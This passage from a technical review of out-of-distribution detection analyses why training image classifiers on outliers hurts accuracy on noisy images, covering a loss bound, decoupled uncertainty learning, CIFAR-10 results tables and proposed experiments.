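The left-hand side is the average cross-entropy on corrupted images of known classes. L_out is the outlier exposure loss on a novel image, and its lowest value is log K. C doesn't depend on the trained network. The distance d is the largest gap, over all pairs of networks of the given design, between how much the two disagree on corrupted images and how much they disagree on novel ones. When a network's predictions on novel images become uniform, the middle term vanishes and the lower bound on its cross-entropy on corrupted images rises.

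The bound is on the loss and doesn't limit accuracy. If a ten-class network gives the true class of every image a probability of 0.11 and each other class 0.099, it classifies them all correctly but has a loss of 2.21, close to the 2.30 of a uniform output.

The bound is also weak. In the proof, C is at most 0.8 for ten classes with unambiguous labels, so the bound is vacuous unless d is below 0.4. Suppose one network gives every noisy dog image its correct class with full confidence and every lorry image uniform probabilities, while another gives uniform probabilities for every image. The two agree on novel images and differ by 0.9 on corrupted ones, so if the design allows such networks, d is at least 0.9 and the theorem rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is likely to be small because novel inputs are so diverse that some of them closely resemble known classes. This assumes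 overlap between novel inputs and known classes, and the conflict under outlier exposure depends on the same condition.

The formula for the ideal output helps explain the lost accuracy. Noisy images of dogs are rare in the training data, so p_in is small and w may be close to zero. The ideal network still ranks "dog" first, because mixing with the uniform distribution doesn't change which class is largest, but the lead can be so small that a slight error in the network's output changes the answer. With w = 0.01 and a true top probability of 0.98, "dog" gets 0.109 and each other class 0.099. Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this. Without DUL's regularisation, the average entropy of the output on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.04 on clean images to 2.28 under the strongest noise. The highest possible value is log 10 = 2.30, so the output was almost uniform. With DUL, it rose to only 1.14.

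They also varied the outlier weight λ for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. Raising λ from 0 to 0.0005 lowered FPR95 from 35% to 8% but raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. Raising it further to 0.5 lowered FPR95 only to 5.6% and raised the error rate to 18.5%. (These error rates are well below those in their main experiments, so only the trend is usable.) A thousandth of the usual weight thus gave most of the benefit with less than half the increase in errors. At λ = 0.0005, an ideal network would move its prediction for an image halfway to uniform only if outliers were 2,000 times as dense around that image as ID images. Yet this small weight works, which suggests that plainly novel images lie in regions where ID images are extremely rare, and that a large λ mostly adds errors.

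#### Decoupled training

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) lets the network vary the amount of evidence for a prediction separately from the predicted probabilities. It treats the network's outputs as the parameters α_1, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means more evidence for the prediction. The parameters (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the first distribution is much more spread out around those values. Its differential entropy, the measure of spread that DUL uses on CIFAR, is −2.6, compared with −4.2 for the second.

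Training starts from an ordinary classifier and fine-tunes it with three terms:

1. the ordinary cross-entropy on ID images;
2. a penalty on each outlier whose spread has not risen by a set margin above its value before fine-tuning;
3. a penalty on any change in the predicted probabilities of outliers, compared with the classifier before fine-tuning.

The network learns to flag outliers by their spread without changing its predictions for them. In the table above, DUL matched or beat ordinary training on noisy images and beat outlier exposure on novel inputs in all three settings. The gains in accuracy on noisy CIFAR images are within the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that DUL removed the damage than that it improved on ordinary training. DUL needed different margins and weights for each pairing of in-distribution data and outliers.

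The most revealing experiment adds DUL's third term, which fixes the predictions on outliers, to the two older methods. The results are for CIFAR-10.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95, novel inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| Outlier exposure, predictions fixed | 96.10 | 87.41 | 29.56 |
| Energy | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| Energy, predictions fixed | 95.19 | 87.45 | 6.17 |

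Fixing the predictions restored accuracy on noisy images for both methods. Outlier exposure lost most of its gain in OOD detection, because its score is the MSP, and the MSP of an outlier can't fall if its predicted probabilities stay put. The energy method kept nearly all of its gain, because a network can shift all the logits of an image up or down, which changes the energy and leaves the softmax probabilities alone. (Zhang and colleagues write that the extra term doesn't substantially improve accuracy with outlier exposure. Their table has it rising by 15 points, and the failure is in OOD detection.)

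So a network can be accurate on noisy images and also detect novel ones if it has a separate quantity for each task, but it can't do both nearly as well if both depend on the MSP. This is the strongest experimental support for the explanation that the trade-off comes from using one score for two tasks. But Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, not the ranking of errors. DUL's predicted probabilities ought to rank errors about as well as those of the classifier it started from, because training is meant to keep its predictions unchanged, but the paper doesn't test this. The novel inputs in the CIFAR experiments were also all far-OOD.

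### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The main uncertainty about the damage from training with outliers is how much of it lies in the score and how much in the features. The following tests would measure this, and the first two need only existing networks.

| Experiment | If the MSP is at fault | If the features are at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank errors by the renormalised probabilities of a network with a reject class | AUROC for errors returns to the level of ordinary training | It stays lower |
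| Rank errors by the classifier outputs of Bitterwolf and colleagues' network with a separate ID-or-outlier output | Same as ordinary training | Lower |
| Freeze the features of a network trained with outlier exposure and retrain its last layer on ID images alone | AUROC for errors recovers | It stays lower |

The second test is the cleanest because the network's two losses act on different outputs and affect each other only through the shared features, so any damage to the ranking has to come from those features. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that sharing the features slightly improved accuracy, which is mildly encouraging, but they did not measure error ranking. They also found that on CIFAR-10 the classifier outputs alone detected novel inputs much better than an ordinary classifier, with an FPR95 of 29% against 53%. On CIFAR-100 there was almost no difference (67.2% against 67.6%).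 Training on outliers had therefore changed the CIFAR-10 features substantially, even without a uniform target.

In the OpenMix ablation, a reject class beat the uniform target. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it is unclear whether Zhu and colleagues renormalised the probabilities. If they did, the formula predicts this result. If they didn't, an ideal network with a reject class would rank errors no better than one trained with outlier exposure, so the advantage must come from how the networks learned.

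The tight-packing explanation also has to cover label smoothing and LogitNorm, so testing it would take a different experiment. One could train networks with different strengths of a penalty on the distance between images of the same class, without changing the labels or logits. If FSU matters in itself, the ranking of errors should get worse as the penalty grows. So that differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison, the AUROC should use only images that all the networks classify correctly or all get wrong.
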